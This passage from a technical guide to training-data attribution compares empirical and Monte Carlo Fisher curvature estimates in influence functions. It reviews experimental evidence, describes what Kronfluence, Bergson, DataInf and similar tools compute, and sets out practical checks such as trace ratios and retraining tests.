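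The design also made agreement more likely. Damping in proportion to the average eigenvalue cancels any difference in overall scale within a layer, and the Kronecker factors pool the output gradients of all tokens. Dai and colleagues also took each of their own models from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, between epochs 14 and 17 of 40. Such a model has not yet begun to do worse on new text, so it has probably memorised much less than the fine-tuned reasoning models that reached 100% accuracy on their training tokens. The result is therefore good evidence for small pretrained models stopped at the right time, but it doesn't show what happens in a heavily fine-tuned model.

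### Agreement is not accuracy

The diffusion experiment measured only how accurate each set of scores was, while the language-model check measured only whether the two sets agreed. How far can one measurement substitute for the other?

The limits follow from treating correlations as angles. The correlation between two lists of numbers is the cosine of the angle between them after subtracting each list's mean. The same holds for rank correlations, with ranks in place of the numbers. A correlation of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees, and an LDS of 0.267 corresponds to 74.5 degrees between the predicted and actual changes.

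If two methods' predictions for random subsets agree as closely as the two rankings of sentences did, and one method is 74.5 degrees from the truth, the other can be between 70.9 and 78.1 degrees from it. Its LDS can then be anywhere between 0.21 and 0.33. So two methods can agree almost perfectly and still differ in LDS by more than the 0.015 in the diffusion experiment. The LDS reaches the ends of that range only if the disagreement points directly towards or away from the truth. A disagreement in a random direction would hardly change the LDS.

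Similar accuracy is even weaker evidence of agreement. Two sets of predictions that are each 74.5 degrees from the truth could be up to 149 degrees apart, a correlation of −0.86. A user therefore cannot tell from the LDS values of 0.252 and 0.267 whether the two matrices would rank the same training images highest.

Agreement between the two lists is more informative when one of them has been tested by retraining. Dai and colleagues ran this test for the empirical Fisher. For each phenomenon, they deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the construction and trained a new model from scratch. For comparison, they did the same with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For every phenomenon and all five models, deleting the high-ranked sentences lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than deleting the random ones did. The additional drop in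 accuracy, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test pairs had a smaller effect, so the scores reflected more than shared vocabulary.

Dai and colleagues did not repeat the retraining with sampled tokens, but their other results suggest how much doing so could have changed the effect. For agreement between determiners and nouns, deleting the top 20,000 sentences lowered the score by 5.4 points more than deleting random ones, and deleting the top 60,000 lowered it by 8.6 points more. The lower 40,000 sentences thus added 3.2 points, or 0.08 points per thousand. If using sampled tokens replaced 6% of the list, about 3,600 sentences near the cut-off, the effect would change by at most about 0.3 points, even if the replacements had no influence. That is half the effect's standard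 deviation between models, which was 0.6 points. The MC Fisher would therefore almost certainly have given the same result for a study that deletes tens of thousands of sentences at once.

The argument is weaker for someone who reads only the first ten results, since a few changes near the top would alter what they see. It also fails when the rankings disagree. Disagreement shows that the choice of matrix matters for the task, but only retraining can show which matrix is better.

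Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so neither tests whether the scores have the right size. Yet the empirical Fisher's most obvious error in the two-group regression was to overstate some effects a hundredfold. Even the MC Fisher did poorly on size in the diffusion experiments. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that its scores predicted rises and falls in loss about equally often, although the loss almost always rose when they removed half of the data. The scores also tended to overestimate the size of the changes. Anyone who needs the actual size of an effect, for instance in a copyright dispute, can't rely on a good LDS from either matrix.

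Another result from the same study is a reason for caution about small differences in LDS. Influence functions are a linear approximation, so they should work better for small changes to the data than for large ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore expected the LDS to improve when they halved the weight of the selected examples instead of removing them. For the loss at step 200 of the 1,000 noise levels, it fell from 0.252 to −0.066, and they could not explain why. Errors unrelated to the choice of Fisher can thus be much larger than a gap of 0.015.

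### Indirect evidence from better curvature

The remaining experiments provide only indirect evidence for choosing between the two Fishers, because none of them varies only whether the labels are observed or sampled. If a matrix closer to the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) gives better scores, the MC Fisher should usually have the advantage, because it converges to the GGN for the usual losses.

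Hong and colleagues' experiments on small digit classifiers test this premise, because only the curvature matrix varied between scores for the same trained network. Scores generally became less accurate with each rougher approximation, and the matrices ranked in much the same order across training times, depths and widths. Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every matrix and larger differences between matrices.

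To measure the quality of a matrix, they applied its inverse to each training gradient and multiplied the result by the true Hessian. A perfect inverse would return the original gradient, so the error is the distance between the result and that gradient. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total error and to the total fall in LDS in an eight-layer network after 10 epochs.

| Step | Share of the error | Share of the fall in LDS |
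|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 4% | 72% |
| Removing links between layers | 7% | 13% |
| Layer-wise GGN to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% (a slight rise) |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% |

The step with the smallest error caused most of the loss in accuracy, while a step with almost a third of the error caused none. The loss depends on which part of the curvature a method gets wrong as well as on the size of the error, so measuring the distance between the empirical Fisher and the GGN would not be enough to predict it.

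The experiment may also hide some of the empirical Fisher's worst errors, which come from directions whose curvature it greatly underestimates. Hong and colleagues used no damping and instead ignored all directions with an eigenvalue below 10^-4 in magnitude. A cut-off like this would remove some of the underestimated directions from the score.

Wang and colleagues kept the target matrix, the damped GGN, fixed and varied how accurately they inverted it. Hong and colleagues report that their solver, ASTRA, improved attribution accuracy over EK-FAC alone across several architectures. This supports the idea that errors in the inverse GGN reduce attribution accuracy. But ASTRA removes errors that come from factorisation, so we can't infer from this result how much using observed labels would reduce accuracy.

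Lev and Wilson compared the exact Fisher with the Hessian as the matrix inside an iterative solver. In that comparison, observed labels enter only through the Hessian's residual term, and neither matrix is an average of outer products at the observed labels. Their work therefore bears on whether a user can drop the residual term, but not on which labels to use after dropping it.

### Evidence from optimiser steps

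Wu and colleagues came closer to comparing the empirical Fisher with the MC Fisher, but they studied optimisation rather than attribution. They multiplied the same average gradient by the inverse of each matrix. For most of training, their improved empirical Fisher gave a step nearer to the exact Fisher's than a one-draw MC Fisher did.

This suggests that sampling alone does not guarantee a better estimate. A matrix built from one draw per input can be noisy enough to perform worse than a well-scaled matrix built from observed labels. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 250 draws per image, so their results do not show how well a single draw would work.

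An optimiser applies the inverse curvature matrix to the average training gradient, which shrinks towards zero as training converges, while an influence score applies it to a query gradient that may point in a very different direction. A matrix could therefore give a good optimisation step but poorly estimate the curvature in the flat directions that a particular query depends on.

### Retrieval with verified queries

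Sindlinger and colleagues compared three treatments of curvature in GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim compares gradients directly without a curvature matrix, TrackStar uses its mixed empirical Fisher, and K-FAC approximates the exact Fisher. Unlike many such comparisons, this one held compression and normalisation fixed, as all three methods used the same kind of randomly projected gradients and scaled them to unit length.

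The design tests whether influence functions find sentences that the model learned from. The researchers chose a grammatical phenomenon or a fact, removed all sentences that their filters linked to it, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For facts, this left 52 queries for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 261 for a model trained on Wikipedia. To isolate the phenomenon or fact, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct and the incorrect version of each query, then counted how many of the top ten belonged to the removed set.

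Correcting for curvature helped, whichever matrix the researchers used. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim, which does not correct for curvature, was consistently the weakest. The share of correct sentences in the top ten reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it reached 35% in the model trained on openly licensed text and 26% in the Wikipedia model.

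It is unclear from the results how much of the difference between K-FAC and TrackStar comes from the labels, because TrackStar also mixes in the query gradients and does not use Kronecker factors. Each model had only one training run, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not tune TrackStar's damping or other settings. The eigenvalue correction, which clearly helped in the diffusion models, made no clear difference here, so they left it out of the main comparison.

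The measure also differs from accuracy under retraining. The filtered models confirm that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but they do not show how much each one mattered or that other sentences had no effect. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and some of these may have been influential. Word matching found the removed sentences for reflexive pronouns in 100% of cases, far more often than any influence method did, because the two versions of such a query differ in a single word. A high score on this test can therefore reflect matching wording as well as a good estimate of curvature.

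## Choosing an estimate and testing the choice

Many users rely on their software's default curvature estimate, so it helps to check which estimate the software computes before testing whether the choice matters for a particular model.

### What current tools compute

Kronfluence is a library for computing influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC. Its README refers users to Grosse and colleagues for the method, which samples labels. The README's example fits all the factors in one call without specifying how to choose labels, so a user who copies it gets the default. Users also write the code for the training task, and a mistake there could replace sampled labels with observed ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which scores fine-tuning data, used the library's default for every setting it does not list.

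In Bergson, the `hessian` command computes the second moment of the training gradients unless the user picks another method. jammastergirish (2026) proposed this default in *Unifies Hessian computation; renames preconditioner → hessian*, and another developer noted in the discussion that the library never computes the true Hessian. Bergson's documentation page *Gradient Preprocessing* identifies these second-moment matrices as empirical Fisher matrices. By default, the library estimates them from 10,000 examples and compresses each layer's gradient to a 16 × 16 matrix.

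The library's K-FAC code can use observed or sampled labels. During development, the programmers found that they had inverted the condition that selects between them, so requesting one kind produced the other. The code also sampled labels for padding, the filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long, which added gradients for predictions that don't exist. The programmers fixed both errors and added a test that compares the K-FAC matrix with an exactly computed Fisher for each kind of label.

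Bergson also offers label smoothing, which is off by default and keeps gradients from vanishing when predictions are very confident. It moves part of the target probability from the observed label to the other labels. This does not turn the empirical Fisher into the exact one. In a two-class model with a smoothing coefficient of 0.1, the target for the observed label is 0.95, so the gradient vanishes at a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. At a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient is 0.04² = 0.0016, about a sixth of the exact weight of 0.0099.

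*dattri-LLM* can save gradients during an ordinary training run and compute scores from them later, without the model or another backward pass. Sampling new labels would require both, so K-FAC factors fitted this way must use observed labels.

TrackStar combines its mixed empirical Fisher with a second correction, the Adam optimiser's running average of squared gradients, which also comes from observed labels. Bergson's TrackStar pipeline multiplies the query and training gradients by C^-1/2, then scales both to unit length. This divides each score by √(g_n^T C^-1 g_n), as in Barshan and colleagues' relative score, but with the mixed matrix in place of the exact Fisher. *LoRIF* inverts an empirical Fisher of compressed gradients and treats TRAK and TrackStar as methods of the same type.

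*DataInf* (2023) also uses observed-label gradients, but it averages the inverses of N small matrices instead of inverting their average. Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, give its formula as

C^-1 ≈ (1/N) Σ_n (1/λ) [I − g_n g_n^T / (λ + ‖g_n‖²)].

Each term in DataInf's average is the exact inverse of g_n g_n^T + λI. An example with no gradient in some direction contributes the full 1/λ there, so the average stays large in any direction where some examples have no gradient. In the two-group regression with λ = 0.05, DataInf gives A a weight of (16.7 + 20)/2 = 18.3 and B a weight of (0.95 + 20)/2 = 10.5. The resulting scores are 1.8 for A and 10.5 for B, whereas the exact inverse of the damped empirical Fisher gives 1.82 for both. DataInf ranks the groups correctly here because it barely corrects for curvature.

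Zhou and colleagues criticise this approximation and propose a more accurate way to invert such matrices. They call the average outer product of gradients computed with the observed labels the Fisher information, but the identity they cite requires labels drawn from the model, and a more accurate inverse does not remove that discrepancy.

| Tool or method | What it inverts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
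| Kronfluence | K-FAC or EK-FAC matrix | Sampled, in the method it implements |
| Bergson, default | Second moment of compressed gradients | Observed |
| *Bergson*, K-FAC and EK-FAC | Factorised matrix | Either, depending on a setting |
| *dattri-LLM*, from saved gradients | K-FAC or EK-FAC matrix | Observed |
| TrackStar | Mixture of training and query second moments | Observed |
| *LoRIF* | Second moment of compressed gradients, low rank | Observed |
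| *DataInf* | One small matrix per example, then averages | Observed |

If the documentation is unclear, a user can test the tool by fitting the factors twice with the same random seed and inputs, but with scrambled labels the second time. If the output-gradient factor changes, the tool uses observed labels. If the factor changes only when the seed changes, the tool samples labels from the model's predictions.

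### A check that needs only forward passes

The cheapest test compares the sizes of the two output-level matrices. Run the trained model over the training set, or a random sample of it, with dropout off. Let y_n be the one-hot label and p_ny the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The traces of the two versions of M_n are

empirical Fisher: ‖p_n − y_n‖² = 1 − 2p_ny + Σ_k p_nk²

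exact Fisher: Tr(diag(p_n) − p_n p_n^T) = 1 − Σ_k p_nk².

The ratio is the average empirical trace over the examples divided by the average exact trace. Suppose a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.99 on every example, and every label is that class. The empirical trace is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002 and the exact trace is 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0001 = 0.0198, so the ratio is about 0.01. If one label in a hundred is the other class, the ratio is 1.

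The difference between the traces is 2(Σ_k p_nk² − p_ny), where Σ_k p_nk² is the average probability the model gives to a label drawn from its own prediction. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the model fits the observed labels better than its own samples, which is a direct sign of memorisation. A ratio above 1 means that it fits the observed labels worse.

The ratio also varies by chance. Redrawing the labels from the recorded predictions a hundred times, and recomputing the ratio each time, shows how much. With 10,000 independent examples at a predicted probability of 0.99, the ratio varies by about 0.1 even when the model is perfectly calibrated. With only 100 examples, chance often brings the ratio down to 0.01, so the check is almost useless.

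A ratio near 1 does not prove that the matrices agree in every direction. The trace sums the diagonal entries, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, even within a single prediction. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on a group of inputs with shared features, but the labels are the first class 80% of the time, the second 20%, and never the third.

| Diagonal entry | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher |
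|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Second class | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Third class | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trace | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The ratio is exactly 1, yet the empirical Fisher underestimates the third class's entry by a factor of nine. Errors can also cancel between groups of examples. For squared error (u − y)²/2, the check compares the average squared residual with 1. If the measurements of B in the two-group regression were 1.41 from their mean instead of 1, the average would be (0.1² + 1.41²)/2 = 1.00, but the estimated curvature for A would still be a hundred times too small.

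The check also omits the Jacobians, which determine how much each example contributes to the parameter-space matrix. For language models, it also omits the cross-token terms that appear when a program takes one outer product per text.

Repeating the check on groups of examples catches some of these failures. Useful groupings for a language model are by text source, by how often the text was repeated in training, and by whether the token is common or rare. If the ratio is similar in every group, even if it is far from 1, the difference is probably mostly one of scale, which a proportional damping rule can account for. If the ratio is 0.01 in one group and 1 in another, the influence rankings may be unreliable.

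### Comparing the two sets of scores

A ratio far from 1 doesn't prove that the scores will differ, because damping and factorisation can hide the gap. The next test is to compute both estimates and compare the results, as Dai and colleagues did before choosing observed labels. A few thousand training inputs are often enough to fit the factors. *Concept Influence* (2026), for example, used 5,000 by default for its EK-FAC matrix, computed with the curvlinops library.

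A comparison of the estimates should change only the labels and keep everything else the same, including the trained parameters, inputs, layers and queries. The curvlinops library is convenient for this because a single setting switches its K-FAC code between observed labels, sampled labels and an exact calculation. The exact version suits classifiers with few classes.

Some models give different gradients for the same example in different batches. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* traces this to optimised attention code and describes a command that detects it. Running such a check first helps users avoid mistaking numerical error for an effect of the labels.

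The next step is to fit the Monte Carlo Fisher at least twice with different label draws. The correlation between the resulting rankings shows how much of any disagreement comes from sampling noise. In curvlinops, the default seed is fixed, so the user must change it between runs. Otherwise the runs draw the same labels and will agree however noisy the estimate is.

Suppose two Monte Carlo rankings correlate at 0.81 with each other and with the empirical Fisher's ranking. If the noise in the two runs is independent, each run correlates at about √0.81 = 0.9 with the average ranking over many draws, and the empirical Fisher correlates with that average at about 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. More draws would then improve the estimate about as much as switching from sampled to observed labels would change it. If the Monte Carlo rankings instead correlate at 0.99 with each other but still at only 0.81 with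 the empirical Fisher's, the difference comes from the labels.

Damping needs the same care. Sensible values to try are 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times each matrix's average eigenvalue, plus any fixed value the user's software applies by default. Ranking the examples by the plain dot product q^T g_n is also useful, because if both matrices give nearly the same order as the dot product, their agreement only shows that the damping outweighs the curvature.

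A rank correlation over the whole training set can stay high even when the top of the ranking changes. Users who read the first 20 results should compare the first 20, separately for each query. Users who plan to delete 5% of the data should compare the top 5%, where two random lists would share 5% of their entries on average.

Problems often show up in self-influence before they show up in the rankings for a query. If many self-influence values are just below N, their upper limit under the empirical Fisher, the matrix has cancelled out the size of the gradients. A user with reliable labels can also deliberately mislabel some examples and count how many each matrix finds. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a LessWrong post, describes one such test, in which 10% of the MNIST labels were wrong. The 10% of examples with the highest self-influence contained about 60%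 of the wrong labels, compared with 10% for a random list. The comparison should include ranking by training loss, which takes no extra computation.

### A small retraining test

If the rankings differ enough to affect a decision, only retraining can show which is better. The most efficient test focuses on the examples on which the rankings disagree. It uses three sets of equal size: examples that only the Monte Carlo Fisher puts in its top list, examples that only the empirical Fisher puts there, and random examples. The model is retrained three times, each time without one of the sets. The better matrix for this purpose is the one whose examples, when removed, change the query result more in the predicted direction.

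Several seeds are necessary because a training run is one draw from a distribution of possible models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes. With five seeds, this design takes 15 retrainings. If the measured effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, the difference between two sets has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/5), or about 0.4 points, and the test would miss differences much below 0.8 points. Using the same five seeds for every set can reduce the standard error.

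Computing the LDS on random subsets tests the scores more broadly but takes far more training runs. *Bergson* fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and scored 50 queries against 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ± 0.015 |

With 50 retrainings instead of 400, the interval for EK-FAC would widen to about ± 0.04, too wide to detect a gap as small as the one between observed and sampled targets in diffusion models. Scoring both matrices against the same retrained models helps, because the two scores then share much of their error.

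The first two rows suggest a different use of the same compute budget. MAGIC differentiates through the entire training run, and SOURCE approximates this from a few checkpoints. The gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC is far larger than any measured effect of the labels, and *Bergson* advises users to choose the method closest to full differentiation that their compute allows. But both methods need intermediate checkpoints, so they can't be used for the pretraining of most open models.

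To test estimates of a single example's influence, users can follow *dattri-LLM*, which trained models for one epoch on 512 short sequences and replayed the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. Removing one sequence changes the loss very little, so the experiment used higher numerical precision and no dropout. Each replay otherwise repeats the original run, so the results apply to that run and the experiment needs repeating with other seeds.

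A shortcut is to compare the scores with the proximal Bregman response function, as Grosse and colleagues did on 500 training examples. This is a good test of an inversion method but a biased test of which labels to use, because the damped GGN is exact for that problem by construction. For models too large to retrain, Bergson's *Evaluation* describes a retrieval test that counts how often the scores find training texts that state a fact. Retrieval tests like this are also biased, because they reward distinctive matches, which the empirical Fisher may favour for reasons unrelated to the effect of deleting those texts.

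The test model should have trained for as many epochs as the real one, whatever the design of the test, because a model that has memorised less will make the empirical Fisher look safer than it is. A smaller test model is acceptable if its trace ratio is similar to the real model's.

### Choices by situation

When the tests take too much compute, the choice has to depend on how the model was trained and what is already on disk. Stored gradients are the most common reason to accept the empirical Fisher. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) examines whether the squared gradients that an optimiser has already accumulated can replace the Fisher's diagonal. According to the paper, computing that diagonal usually takes about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so reusing the squared gradients saves little for anyone who still has the model.

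| Situation | Reasonable choice | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised fine-tuning data | Monte Carlo Fisher with several draws per input, or exact products | The empirical Fisher nearly vanishes on well-fitted labels, by different amounts for different examples | A trace ratio far below 1; or so few sampled labels that differ from the observed ones that repeated draws give different rankings |
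| Pretraining on a large corpus, with few repeats | Either; sampled labels if the gradients have to be computed again anyway | The model is close to calibrated on its training text, and sampling then adds little or no cost | A trace ratio that varies between sources, or falls on repeated documents |
| Noisy labels | Monte Carlo Fisher | The empirical Fisher caps self-influence and can hide a wrong label behind its own large gradient | Self-influence values crowded near N, or a list that finds fewer planted errors than training loss does |
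| A loss without a likelihood | GGN from the output-level Hessian | The loss defines no distribution from which to sample labels | Code that samples from a softmax anyway, or a negative second derivative of the loss |
| Gradients already stored | Empirical Fisher, with each outer product divided by ‖r_n‖² if the r_n are available | It needs no new backward passes | Rankings that differ from a Monte Carlo Fisher on a subset, or gradients saved at different stages of training |
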